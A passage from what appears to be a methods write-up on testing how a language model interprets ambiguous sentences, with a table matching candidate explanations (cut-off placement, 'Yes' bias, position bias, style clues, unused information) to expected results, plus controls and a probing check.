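The tester then runs all 1,600 prompts again with the source sentence and its context removed, for a total of 3,200. If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can combine the two wordings and the two orders as described earlier. Across the pairs, the tester mainly compares how often the correct reading gets the higher value when each reading is shown alone with how often the model chooses it when both are shown together.

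The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Separate values, compared | Choice between both | Choice with the source removed | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly placed cut-off | High | About the same | About 50% | Yes/No verdicts are poor, but the two wordings agree |
| Preference for "Yes" | High | About the same | About 50% | The model often calls the same reading both correct and wrong |
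| Preference for a position or label | High | About the same once the orders are combined | About 50% | Many choices change when the order changes |
| Clue in the style of the readings | Lower | High | Above 50% | The gap shrinks after the tester rewrites both readings in one style |
| Second reading shows which feature matters | Lower | High | About 50% | A hint about that feature raises the separate values to the same level |
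| Model uses the information only when choosing | Lower | High | About 50% | The hint does not help |

Several explanations can be true at once, so real results may fall between the rows. With 200 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 43% and 57% when the source is removed. A gap of less than about 8 points between separate values and choices could also be due to chance.

The tester could rule out style clues more firmly with the control described earlier, which gives each sentence a second context that makes the other reading correct. Villuri and colleagues did something similar with puzzles about an ant walking on a grid. Every wrong final position they offered was the right answer to another puzzle, and a classifier that saw only the positions scored exactly 50%.

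Another useful check is to remove only the ambiguous sentence and keep its context. The context "Anna has never met John's wife" is enough alone to reject the paraphrase "John and Anna are married to each other". If the model does as well without the ambiguous sentence as with it, the test may be measuring whether a paraphrase fits the context rather than how the model interprets the sentence.

If the results match the last row of the table, a probe can help show whether the information was missing or unused. The tester would train the probe on activations from single-reading prompts and test it on new sentences. If the probe identifies the correct readings in the new sentences, but not when the source is removed, that would suggest the model had the information and did not use it in its answers. If the probe can't identify them even with the source present, the information may be absent,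 or it may be in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.
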